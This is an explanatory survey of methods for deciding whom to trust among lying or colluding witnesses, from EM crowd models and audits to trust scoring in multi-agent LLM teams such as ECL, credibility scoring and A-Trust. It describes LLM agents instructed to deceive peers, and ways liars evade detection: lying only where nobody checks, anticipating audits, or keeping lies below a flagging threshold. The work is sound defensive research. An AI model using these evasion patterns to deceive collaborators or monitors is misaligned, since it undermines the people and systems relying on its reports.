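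Gradient descent can also end up trusting the liars. If every contradiction between a liar and an honest agent has size 8, and everyone starts with a trust of 1, each honest agent has a weighted contradiction of 24 (from three liars) and each liar has one of 16 (from two honest agents). The honest agents therefore lose trust faster, which reduces the weight of their contradictions with the liars. Training ends with the liars at 1 and the honest agents at 0. It can also reach the correct answer, but only if the honest agents start with considerably more trust than the liars.

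*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) defines an agent as trustworthy to the degree that its information agrees with trusted agents and with physical laws. The first criterion is circular. When two groups of agents contradict each other, only the group that the learner trusts first will agree with trusted agents. Physical laws can show which group is lying if the lie breaks one, for instance if an object would have to jump across a room, but a competent liar can avoid that.

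A learner that is itself one of the honest agents has an advantage over an outside observer, because it can fix its trust in itself at 1, since it doesn't doubt its own sensors. In the example with contradictions of size 8, the loss is then lowest when the learner trusts the other honest agent fully and the three liars not at all. This works only if the learner has itself observed what the liars are lying about. Evidence from outside the reports can also reveal who is lying. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) cites a proof that signals about the trustworthiness of the communication links can expose malicious agents even when they are the majority.

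Sulc warns that several attackers that agree with one another could outvote the healthy drones, and with this loss two attackers out of five can be enough. Suppose both attackers report that a blocked cell is clear, and only one of the three healthy drones can see it. If that drone's contradiction with each attacker has size 10, its total is 20, which is above the 14 that removes all trust, while each attacker's total is only 10. As trust in the healthy drone falls, so do the attackers' totals, and trust settles at 0 for the healthy drone and 1 for each attacker.

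The other two healthy drones can't help the third, even if they agreed with it about every other cell on the map, because the loss counts only contradictions. NeST-Bayes does treat agreement as evidence, which could help the healthy drone here, but colluding drones can also agree by reporting the same false object.

### Lies that nobody can check

If nobody contradicts an agent, its weighted contradiction is 0 and the formula gives it a trust of 1, even if it has lied. An attacker that flies alone to a far corner of the map and invents an obstacle there adds nothing to the loss. If it also reports truthfully wherever another drone can see, it keeps full trust for the whole flight, and the team avoids an open route. The carefully chosen lies in the tests by Wang and colleagues depend on the same weakness, since a false object that no neighbour can see always has a positive value to the attacker.

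High trust can therefore mean either that an agent has passed many checks or that nobody has checked it. In the diplomacy game, France, Germany and England each caught Turkey in a lie and stopped trusting it, while Italy, which Turkey hadn't lied to, still trusted it at the starting value of 0.92. Sulc lists such untested values among the method's limitations and advises reading a learned value together with the evidence behind it. A learner could do this by recording how many checks each agent has faced, much as the beta distribution records how many orders a score is based on.

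A learner can often check reports from robots that look at the same ground against each other, but it has fewer chances to do this in a market. If another bakery reports that North Mill delivered on time eight times out of eight, that doesn't contradict the learner's own record of three out of four, because the two records cover different deliveries. Witnesses contradict each other only when they describe the same event, such as one van's arrival at a shared market, so a liar can avoid contradiction by lying only about deliveries that nobody else saw.

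## What can be learned when most witnesses lie?

The contradiction loss in the previous section tends to favor the larger group, so it can fail when most witnesses tell the same lie. A better statistical method cannot fully solve this problem. Reports show who agrees with whom and how often, but a population of honest witnesses and a population that reverses every answer can produce exactly the same reports. To distinguish the two populations, the learner needs either an assumption about the witnesses or evidence that doesn't come from them.

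### Estimating the truth and the witnesses together

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with errors in patient records, where the true answer may never become available. Its model estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together. It assumes that each observer's error rates are fixed and that, given the truth, observers err independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption.

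The simplest version gives each witness i a single accuracy pᵢ, the probability that its report is right. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls this the one-coin model. A two-coin model would give a witness one accuracy for punctual vans and another for late ones.

Suppose witnesses A, B and C all report whether each of the same 100 vans reached the market on time. Each van was equally likely to be on time or late, and the learner saw none of them arrive.

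| Reports | Number of arrivals |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 61 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 21 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 9 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 9 |

The learner can apply the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the accuracies:

1. It starts by taking the majority's answer as true for every arrival. A and B then have an accuracy of 0.91, and C has 0.79.
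2. It uses these accuracies to calculate how probable each answer is. When C disagrees with A and B, the answer from A and B has a probability of (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.21) / (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.21 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.79), or 0.965. The majority's answer has a probability of 0.79 when A or B disagrees, and 0.997 when all three agree.
3. It recalculates each witness's accuracy as the average probability that the witness was right. A and B drop to 0.901 and C to 0.758.
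4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The accuracies settle at 0.90 for A and B and 0.75 for C. The first vote overestimated all three, C's most of all, because each witness's own vote helped decide which answer counted as right. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives the same steps for questions with any number of possible answers.

The learner can then overrule a majority on a particular arrival. If one witness has an accuracy of 0.95 and the two who contradict it each have 0.75, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the first witness's answer. Even though the learner has never seen a van arrive, it should believe the first witness with a probability of 0.68.

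### The mirror image

If the learner had started by assuming that the majority was always wrong, A and B would have begun at 0.09 and C at 0.21. The same steps would have settled at 0.10 for A and B and 0.25 for C, with every estimated answer reversed. This solution fits the reports exactly as well as the first.

To see why, let yⱼ be the truth about arrival j and xᵢⱼ witness i's report on it. The probability of that report is pᵢ if xᵢⱼ = yⱼ and 1 − pᵢ if not. The likelihood is the product of these factors over all reports, together with a factor of ½ for each arrival from the even prior odds. Now reverse every yⱼ and replace every pᵢ by 1 − pᵢ:

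- A report that matched the truth no longer matches it, so its factor is 1 − (1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ, as before.
- A report that didn't match now does, so its factor is 1 − pᵢ, as before.
- The prior factor for each arrival is still ½.

The likelihood is therefore unchanged. It also stays the same if the learner sums over all possible lists of truths instead of picking one, because the swap pairs each list with its reverse.

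This holds for any number of reports. After a million arrivals, the learner could be nearly certain that A's accuracy is either 0.90 or 0.10, but it still could not tell which.

From the reports, the learner can infer that A and B are more informative than C and which arrivals probably belong in the same category. It only needs to find out which category is "on time". If it sees a single van arrive on time, as all three witnesses had reported, that observation is 243 times as likely under the first solution as under its mirror image. One observation can have this much effect because the model assumes that the witnesses behave the same way on every arrival, which would not be true of liars who choose when to lie.

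Uneven prior odds also break the tie. If the learner knows that 80% of vans arrive on time, it can reject a solution in which 80% are late. But it must know this from some other source, because if it estimates the share from the same reports, the swap also changes that estimate from 80% to 20%, and the two solutions are tied again.

*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists three assumptions that researchers typically use to exclude the mirror image: every witness is right at least half the time, the average accuracy is at least one half, or one particular witness is right at least half the time. The last assumption could hold even if nearly everyone else lies, but the learner has to know which witness that is.

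### Assuming an honest majority

Starting the EM algorithm from a majority vote effectively assumes that most witnesses are honest. The algorithm then improves the fit from that starting point, and Zhang and colleagues warn that different starting points can lead to different solutions.

The assumption works well while it is true. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested several ways of combining answers from 40 ordinary workers and five experts, and added up to 40 saboteurs. Maximum likelihood and one Bayesian method kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool. A weighted vote deteriorated much sooner and did worse than a simple majority vote once saboteurs reached about 30%. The statistical methods' results also varied more between runs as the number of saboteurs grew. Even with all 40 saboteurs, honest workers were still a slight majority, so the test doesn't cover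 the case where most witnesses lie.

A single liar can create that case with a Sybil attack, for instance by opening thirteen accounts in a market with twelve honest bakeries.

Collusion causes a different problem because it violates the independence assumption. Suppose three honest witnesses are each right 90% of the time, while two colluders always give the same answer, chosen by a new coin toss each time. The Dawid–Skene model can fit these reports with the honest three as accurate and the colluders as guessers, or with the colluders as perfect and the honest three as guessers. Over 100 arrivals, the second fit typically has a likelihood about a hundred million times higher, because two independent guessers would almost never agree 100 times in a row and the model can only account for the colluders' agreement by treating them as accurate.

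A good starting point can still lead the learner to the honest solution here. Starting from a majority vote, the honest witnesses have an estimated accuracy of 0.865 and the colluders 0.635, and the next round lowers the colluders to 0.54. The estimates move towards the honest solution even though it isn't the one with the highest likelihood. If there are four colluders, they outvote the three honest witnesses every time, so the learner starts them at an accuracy of 1, and no later step lowers it.

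### Why the Byzantine threshold is different

A result in distributed computing also sets a minimum share of honest participants. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

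If messages are unsigned, a commander and two lieutenants can't guarantee agreement when one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave conflicting orders. He must attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and did tell the second lieutenant to retreat, the second must retreat for the same reason, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the second lieutenant would have to show the commander's signed order, and the problem becomes solvable for any number of traitors.

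The generals need a common plan, whereas the learner wants to know a fact. Loyal generals could all agree to attack and all be wrong about the city's defences. The learner also doesn't need two-thirds of the witnesses to be honest, because the traitors do their damage by telling different generals different things, which doesn't arise when a single learner hears every witness directly. Signatures don't help the learner in the same way, since a witness can sign a lie about a van. Several learners who have to act on a shared estimate face both problems, because they must agree and also be right.

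### What an audit costs

An *audit* compares a report with evidence that doesn't depend on any witness. The bakery's program could put a camera at the market gate, or check witnesses' reports about its own deliveries. It can also compare reports with those of a witness known to be honest, though that witness may make mistakes.

Suppose the learner wants to distinguish a witness who is right 90% of the time from one who is right half the time. It audits n randomly chosen reports and accepts the witness if more than 70% are correct. Each type of witness would have to deviate from its expected score by at least 0.2 to end up on the wrong side. Hoeffding's bound, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, gives a probability of at most

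exp(−2n × 0.2²) = exp(−0.08n)

for each of the two mistakes. To keep this below 5%, n must be at least ln(20) / 0.08 = 37.4, so 38 audits are enough.

Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it doesn't use the exact distribution of the results. An exact binomial calculation shows that 13 audits suffice if the learner accepts witnesses with at least ten correct reports. The learner needs more audits when the two witnesses are closer in accuracy. Under Hoeffding's bound, distinguishing 60% accuracy from 50% takes 600 audits.

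The number of arrivals the learner must watch doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of witnesses. If 100 witnesses report on the same arrivals, watching one arrival tests all of them. To have at most a 5% chance of misjudging any good witness, and the same for any guesser, the learner needs to watch 96 arrivals instead of 38.

If the anchor is honest but imperfect, it is harder to tell an accurate witness from a guesser. When the anchor is right 90% of the time, an equally accurate witness agrees with it 82% of the time, and a guesser agrees half the time. The learner needs 59 shared reports to tell them apart. The other witness must also not know the anchor's answers in advance, or it could copy them.

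Audits here serve only to identify liars, though they may also deter lying. Rare lies are hard to find. A witness who lies in one report out of 50 has a 46% chance of passing 38 random audits. If the witness can predict which reports the learner will audit, it can tell the truth in those and lie in all the others.

### Checking groups instead of individuals

A learner can save work by using the reports to sort witnesses into groups and then auditing the groups. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied this in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* for a crowd of raters, most of whom may be unreliable and may collude. The learner wants to find the best items in a large collection, and it can rate a few of them itself.

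Their version of the symmetry covers liars who do more than reverse their answers. When fewer than half the raters are reliable, an adversary can create dishonest raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled. For example, if honest raters consistently prefer mills 1 and 2 to mills 3 and 4, the dishonest ones might just as consistently prefer mills 3 and 4. The learner can then tell which group is honest only by using its own ratings.

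If a fraction α of the raters is reliable, they should form one group with similar rankings, and there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. With α = 0.2, the learner has at most five candidate groups to check against its own ratings. In practice, two raters may have rated no items in common, so the algorithm has to infer the groups from the whole table of ratings.

The learner's workload grows as log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²), where β is the share of items it wants to select and ε is the loss in average quality it will tolerate. It doesn't grow with the number of raters. Each rater's workload grows as 1/(βα³ε⁴) when there are as many items as raters. Halving α therefore multiplies each rater's work by eight but adds little to the learner's. These formulas give only growth rates, not the number of ratings a particular learner needs, so they are hard to compare with the 38 audits above.

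The method assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and rank the items roughly as the learner would. The learner should collect everyone else's ratings before making its own, so that the liars can't adapt to its ratings. The algorithm doesn't need questions with known answers. Steinhardt and colleagues consider such questions unsuitable for open-ended tasks and think they may not work when students collude to raise one another's grades.

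### Learning trust over one-way links

In a network of robots, one robot may hear another without being able to reply. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol that lets the legitimate agents in such a network identify every malicious one, including those they can't hear directly.

Each time agent i hears from agent j, it also gets a trust signal α between 0 and 1, derived from physical properties of the communication channel rather than the content of the message. The signal is noisy but averages more than ½ for legitimate senders and less than ½ for malicious ones. Agent i adds up α − ½ over time and trusts j as long as the total isn't negative. For agents it can't hear, it averages the opinions of the neighbours it currently trusts.

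Suppose robot 1 hears robot 2, and only robot 2 hears robot 3, which is malicious. Robot 2 learns from its own signal to distrust robot 3. Robot 1 learns from its own signal to trust robot 2, and then adopts robot 2's opinion of robot 3. A malicious neighbour can mislead robot 1 until robot 1 has classified it as malicious.

Akgün and colleagues prove that all legitimate agents eventually classify everyone correctly with probability 1, whatever the number of malicious agents. The proof depends on four conditions:

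- information can travel from any legitimate agent to any other through legitimate agents alone
- at least one legitimate agent hears each malicious agent directly
- the trust signal has a constant average above ½ for legitimate senders and another below ½ for malicious ones
- successive signals about the same agent are independent, given what that agent is.

For every malicious agent, at least one legitimate agent therefore directly receives independent evidence about it, and on average this evidence indicates that it is malicious.

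The simulations had 40 legitimate agents and 60 malicious ones. The malicious agents knew everyone's status and always reported the opposite. The signal averaged 0.55 for legitimate agents and 0.45 for malicious ones. The legitimate agents were linked either in a ring or at random, and all 500 trials of each network reached the correct classification. This took 113 rounds on average in the ring and 58 in the random network, because information takes longer to travel around a ring. In both networks, errors increased at first because the legitimate agents initially trusted everyone.

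Legitimate agents can misjudge a malicious agent that none of them hears. In a small test with two legitimate and two malicious agents, the legitimate agents could hear only one of the malicious ones. That agent persuaded them to trust its partner before they learned to distrust the agent itself. They had no evidence of their own about the partner, so their opinion of it never changed, and they misclassified it in all ten trials.

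The theorem assumes that the signal is reliable. An attacker that could imitate the physical properties of a legitimate transmission would violate the third condition. A signal that detects forged identities might also fail to expose a robot that uses its real identity but lies about what it sees.

### When 80% of evaluators are biased

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) considers an agent that learns from evaluators who score its actions. The evaluators are the witnesses here, and most of them may reward the wrong thing. If the agent maximises the average score, it can become very good at pleasing the majority and never learn the real task.

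Their method, Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), gives all evaluators equal weight at first. At a random 10% of steps in the main experiments, the agent gets an independent signal z about how good its action was. It multiplies the weight of an evaluator who gave the score y by

exp(−η |y − z|)

where η sets how fast trust changes, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The agent trains on the weighted average of the evaluators' scores. The update resembles weighted majority, except that the agent needs to check only some of the scores.

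In the first experiment, the agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 20 points and lava worth −50. Another square contains "candy", which has no real value. The 80% of evaluators who are biased score candy at +10 and lava at −1. The audit signal covers lava. With η = 0.5, one audited step into lava multiplies a biased evaluator's weight relative to a truthful one's by exp(−24.5), or about 2 in 100 billion. The agent learned to avoid the lava and stopped going for the candy, whereas agents that used the mean or median of the scores went for the candy.

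The lies about candy failed only because the same evaluators also lied about lava. Evaluators who told the truth about lava and lied about candy would presumably have kept their weight, because the lava audit doesn't test what they say about candy.

The second experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward. Eight of ten evaluators penalised movement. ESA learned to hop about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the standard agent learned to stand still. The strength of this result depends on what the audit signal contained. In one place the paper describes it as a check that the robot moves when it makes an effort, but the list of settings gives it as the true reward. If it was the true reward, the agent received it at about 5,000 of its 50,000 steps. The experiment doesn't include an agent trained on those audited steps alone, so it is unclear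 how much the evaluators' scores added.

Ghasemi and Crowley also compared ESA with Dawid–Skene on a task where the agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Dawid–Skene did best when 20% of evaluators were biased, began to deteriorate at 40% and failed at 60%. At 80%, it lost as much reward as a plain average of the scores, and its losses grew in proportion to the number of steps, while ESA's grew more slowly. When all the evaluators were biased, every method failed. According to the paper, ESA then stops trusting anyone, but the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1 after every audit, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

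The proof that ESA works requires at least one truthful evaluator, and every biased evaluator's average distance from the audit signal must exceed every truthful one's by at least some margin γ. After t audits, the total weight of the biased evaluators is then at most

(number of biased / number of truthful) × exp(−ηγt)

With eight biased evaluators, two truthful ones, η = 0.5 and γ = 1, this falls below 1% after 12 audits, or about 120 steps. ESA therefore needs independent evidence that nobody in the majority controls and that covers enough of what they lie about to distinguish them from the truthful evaluators.

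A second theorem covers evaluators who reduce their bias when they lose influence. It assumes that z equals the true reward on average, with noise of typical size σ. This is a much stronger requirement than a rule about lava, which gives no information about the value of the other squares. If the assumption holds, an evaluator whose average bias exceeds 2σ must lose weight relative to the truthful ones. But if eight evaluators all favour the same wrong option by slightly less than 2σ, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they lose influence, and a small bias is enough to change the agent's choice when two options are nearly equal in value.

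## Can an agent be trained to decide whom to believe?

The learners described so far mostly adjust their trust with a hand-written formula, such as halving the weight of a witness who was wrong. A designer can also train the trust decision, either by putting the learner among unreliable agents and rewarding it for good outcomes, or by showing it labelled examples of bad messages. The learner can then learn rules that nobody wrote down, but only from the kinds of unreliable agent it meets in training.

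### Learning which neighbours to ignore

An early case comes from Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Sixteen agents stand on a four-by-four grid and can exchange messages only with their immediate neighbours. They have to agree on 0 or 1, and the right answer is always 1. Each reliable agent starts with the right answer with a probability between 70% and 100%, depending on the experiment. The agents then repeat three steps thirty times:

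1. Every agent sends its current value to its neighbours.
2. Each reliable agent chooses at random among its own value and those of the neighbours it trusts, and adopts the chosen value.
3. Each reliable agent may switch its trust in one neighbour on or off.

The unreliable agents always send 0. If everyone trusts everyone, one such agent can eventually turn the whole grid to 0. A reliable agent with four neighbours, one of them unreliable, copies the false value one time in five and then passes it on. The false value can start spreading again even after all the reliable agents reach 1, but once they all reach 0 they stay there, because no agent has a 1 left to copy.

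An agent earns +1 when it and all its neighbours hold the value 1, and −1 otherwise. It uses Q-learning to learn when to switch its trust, estimating how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The reward depends on the right answer, so somebody has to know it during training.

After 20,000 training episodes, the reliable agents held the right value more often than agents that trusted everyone, a statistically significant advantage. The method performed about as well on grids of up to 100 agents. But "oracle" agents, which knew from the start who was reliable, trusted their neighbours much more than the trained agents did. The trained agents often kept their own value when a reliable neighbour could have helped them.

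The agents' learned behaviour is also quite narrow. An agent decides whether to switch its trust by looking only at which neighbours it currently trusts, not at what they have sent. It can therefore learn to ignore the neighbour on its left, but not to ignore whichever neighbour keeps sending 0. If the unreliable agent moved after training, the others would keep ignoring its old position.

The reward formula is puzzling too. An unreliable neighbour never holds the value 1, so an agent next to one would get −1 whatever it did, and would have nothing to learn from. Presumably the program checks only the reliable neighbours. If so, computing the reward also requires knowing which neighbours are reliable.

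### Judging peers by their past answers

A language model can read a record of what other agents have said before, but it might not use the record. In the experiments in *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question after seeing several other agents' answers, along with five earlier questions and each agent's answers to them. The record doesn't include the correct answers, so the model has to judge from its own knowledge which agents were right.

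Zhou and colleagues began with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and rewarded small models for correct answers. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 86.5% on maths problems when it could read the peers' reasoning. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles in the final question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. Accuracy fell only to 81.1%, which suggests that the model was judging the peers' arguments and hardly using their records.

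Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) therefore splits the task in two:

1. The model sees only the earlier questions and answers, assesses the peers, and names the most trustworthy one.
2. It then sees its own assessment, the new question and the peers' new answers, and gives its answer.

In the main version, training rewards the first stage for naming the peer who is really reliable and the second for answering correctly. The designer thus needs an answer key and must also know which peer is reliable, which is easy when the designer created the peers. The separation matters. When the researchers gave both rewards to a model that saw everything at once, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it learned to guess the reliable peer from cues in the new answers. With two stages, it rose to 81.1%. (In these runs the model saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning.)

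The main experiments used four peers. In the adversarial version, the same language model played all four, arguing for the correct answer as one peer and for wrong answers as the other three. The table shows the results on 90 test questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, when the peers gave only their answers. Zhou and colleagues trained the two Qwen models. The other three models just followed the two-stage instructions.

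| Model | Accuracy alone | With peers, no record | With peers and ECL | Named the reliable peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The peers' answers helped little or not at all without the record, but every model improved with it. The reliable peer was always right, so a model could have matched its figure in the last column by copying the peer it had named. GPT-5-mini identified the reliable peer in 98.9% of cases but answered only 87.8% of the questions correctly.

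The benefit of training is less clear than that of the two stages. Qwen 3-8B's score rose from 70.0% to 83.3% after training, but Qwen 3-4B's fell slightly from 84.4%.

The method also depends on the model's ability to grade the old answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the two trained Qwen models named the reliable peer only 52.5% and 40% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The three larger models named it at least 85% of the time.

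The adversarial peers were also unusually easy to tell apart, because each was always right or always wrong. The earlier example required 13 checked reports to distinguish a witness who is right 90% of the time from one who is right half the time, so five would not have been enough.

### Sharing out the reward

ECL starts each question with a fixed record. A team that works together for longer can instead keep a running score for each member, as Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, propose. Several agents discuss a question, and a coordinator combines their answers, giving more weight to agents with higher credibility. A judge then gives the team's answer a reward r between −1 and 1. If agent i has credibility C and contributed a share c to the answer, its new credibility is

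C × (1 + ηcr)

where η sets how fast credibility changes. Suppose η is 0.1 and an agent with a credibility of 0.5 contributed 40% of a completely wrong answer. Its credibility drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.04), or 0.48. It would take 17 such failures to halve the agent's credibility, which weighted majority does after a single mistake.

Working out the shares is the hard part. One option is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much the reward changes when an agent joins, over all the orders in which the team could have formed. With five agents, this means evaluating all 32 possible subsets. If the agents talk to one another, each subset would have to rerun the discussion, so Ebrahimi and colleagues instead have a language model read the original discussion and estimate the shares.

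Those estimates can be poor. In one printed example, the team answered C when the correct answer was B. The agent that had answered C from beginning to end kept its credibility, while an agent that had started with the correct answer lost 2%. (The numbers in the example fit a slightly different formula, in which an agent with exactly one-fifth of the contribution neither gains nor loses.)

In the main tests, two honest agents worked with three instructed to introduce subtle errors. With a coordinator that used credibility scores, a team of Qwen2.5 agents reached 75.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 10.5 points more than with a coordinator that ignored credibility. Across the models and tasks, the difference ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51. On a set of maths and statistics questions, with one to four adversaries in a team of five, accuracy stayed around 31% with credibility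 scores and never exceeded 24% without them.

A simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were adversaries. The adversaries sometimes changed to the correct answer during the discussion, so there were fewer adversarial votes than the team's make-up suggests. Majority voting also needs no judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues think errors in the estimated shares may have led their coordinator to favour adversaries.

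The results depend heavily on the judge, which was normally GPT-4o mini. Replacing it with a three-billion-parameter Llama model cut the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini often rewarded programs that didn't work, although it had a reference solution and a set of tests. On 50 programming tasks, the team with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%, while a single agent solved 32% before any discussion.

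A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving that judge the task itself might then be more effective. If a reference answer exists, a learner could compare each agent's answer with it directly instead of estimating contributions. The method makes most sense for joint work such as a report, where a judge can assess the result but nobody can mark each agent's part as true or false.

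### Reading a model's attention

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced A-Trust, which judges a message before anyone acts on it. When a language model reads a text, it gives each word (or part of a word) a weight, called attention, that determines how much that word affects what comes next. Llama 3.1 8B calculates these weights separately in 32 "heads" in each of its 32 layers. A-Trust averages the attention a message gets across the layers, which reduces the message to 32 numbers, one for each head position.

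Six small classifiers then use these numbers to estimate the probability of six faults: that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. They were trained on more than 20,000 messages, each with either no fault or exactly one. The system blocks a message if any of the six probabilities exceeds a threshold. When its estimate of whether a message is factually correct is uncertain, it queries another language model that can search the web.

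A-Trust needs labelled messages for training and an outside source for uncertain facts, but it doesn't need to know anything about the sender. It can therefore judge a witness's first message, before the witness has a track record.

He and colleagues tested A-Trust on teams of language-model agents under four attacks. One attack alters messages on their way between agents, another changes an agent's instructions so that it makes subtle errors, and the other two insert errors or misleading information into what agents say. A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages, while asking a language model to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%. In teams not under attack, A-Trust wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of the messages on questions the team answered correctly.

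When four agents passed messages along a chain to answer physics questions, the team's error rate was 41.7% without an attack and 69.3% when an attacker had changed an agent's instructions. A-Trust lowered the error rate under attack to 51.4%, reversing about two-thirds of the increase. When there was no attack, it raised teams' error rates by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

The system can also remove an agent if it flags more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last twenty questions. This rule caught every attacker and removed no honest agent. But an attacker that lies in half of its messages would probably escape. If the system flags 85% of the attacker's lies and 8% of its honest messages, that is about 46% of all its messages, far below the 80% limit.

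A simple lie may also have none of the faults that A-Trust checks for. "The van arrived at six" and "the van arrived at nine" are equally clear, relevant and well written, and a web search won't show which is true. If the model reading them has no information about the van, its attention probably won't show which is true either.

### Lies that training did not include

A learner may recognise only the kinds of lie it was trained on, just as the rule in the second section failed with new witnesses.

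A-Trust has the best results against this objection. It was trained on messages from existing collections and GPT-4o, yet it caught most of the malicious messages from four attacks developed in earlier, separate research. However, the attacks mainly put errors into maths, programming and general questions, and the training data covers the same kinds of task. The attacks also predate A-Trust, so nobody designed them to get past it.

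The other evidence is weaker or less favourable. Fung and colleagues repeated their experiment with unreliable agents that send 0 or 1 at random, and the trained agents again did better than those that trusted everyone. But the agents were apparently trained from scratch in each experiment, so the result shows that the training method works on two kinds of unreliable agent, not that an agent trained on one kind can handle the other. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave all their adversaries similar instructions, and they warn that a model specially trained to deceive might avoid detection.

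Zhou and colleagues directly tested a change in the peers' behaviour. In one test they again swapped the peers' roles in the final question, and in another they made every peer wrong. The results below are for the 40 test questions from GPQA, with the peers giving only their answers. None of these three models had special training. In the last column, the model also received an answer it had worked out on its own before considering the peers.

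| Model | Alone | Trusted peer right | Trusted peer wrong | All peers wrong | All peers wrong, own answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

The trained models had the same weakness. On MMLU-Pro, when the trusted peer was wrong, Qwen 3-4B fell from 82.2% to 63.3% and Qwen 3-8B from 83.3% to 62.2%, both lower than they would have scored alone.

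Zhou and colleagues treat these drops as evidence that ECL works, since a model that ignored the record would not have been misled. That is correct, but the drops also show what a witness can gain by telling the truth until the learner believes it. For Gemini 3 Flash, trusting the peer adds 7.5 points when the peer is right and costs 55 when it is wrong. It therefore does better alone if the trusted peer is wrong more than about 12% of the time. (One question is worth 2.5 points here, so this is only a rough figure.)

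GPT-5-mini gains less from a reliable peer and also loses less when that peer becomes unreliable. It appears to rely more on its own knowledge to check the peer's answers, which would explain why it didn't simply copy the reliable peer in the earlier test and why it lost less here.

When all the peers were wrong, the record lowered the scores of all three models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% when it saw the peers' answers without the record, but 35.0% with ECL. Including its own answer recovered 20 points, but its score was still far below the 90.0% it achieved alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding cases like these to the training. This might teach a model to keep some doubt about a trusted peer, but it would presumably also make the model use good advice less.

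### Trust without reports

A learner that uses no reports can't be misled by a false one. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, take this route with Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), in which an agent adjusts its trust only according to what happens to it. If T is its current trust, the new value is

T + αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T)

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Here s measures how favourable the outcome was, d measures how harmful or unfair it was, and T̄ is a long-run average of trust. The constants α, β and γ set how strongly each part counts. For example, let α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, and let both T and T̄ start at 0.5. A fully favourable outcome raises trust to 0.6. If a fully harmful one follows and the average has hardly moved, trust falls to about 0.29. The last term slowly pulls trust back towards its long-run average.

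Trust then affects how much the agent experiments. The agent tends to keep to what has worked when trust is high and the situation is stable, and it experiments more when its trust fluctuates a lot. The designer has to decide what counts as a good or bad outcome in each game, but no judge has to label anyone as honest.

Chen and colleagues tried this in three games. In the first, agents collect resources on a grid, and each place needs time to recover after a harvest. Over 30 runs, agents with ETL had fewer conflicts and left more resources than agents that used the same learning method without trust.

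The second game takes place in a tower with four floors and one agent on each. A platform with four units of food moves down from the top, and each agent may take up to two. Everyone can eat if each takes one, but if the top two agents take two each, the others get nothing. Agents earn a reward for what they eat and a penalty for starving, and they change floors at random after every round. ETL had a success rate above 90%, while two standard learning methods never achieved stable cooperation. When the researchers forced every agent to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, success fell to almost zero and took around 3,000 episodes to get back above 90%.

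The third game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. ETL played 500-round matches against simple strategies, including some that cooperated or defected at first and then switched. It started each match without experience of its opponent, so the matches also tested it against unfamiliar behaviour. ETL cooperated with players that did the same, and stopped when an opponent began to defect. It had the highest share of matches with an average above 2.5 points per round.

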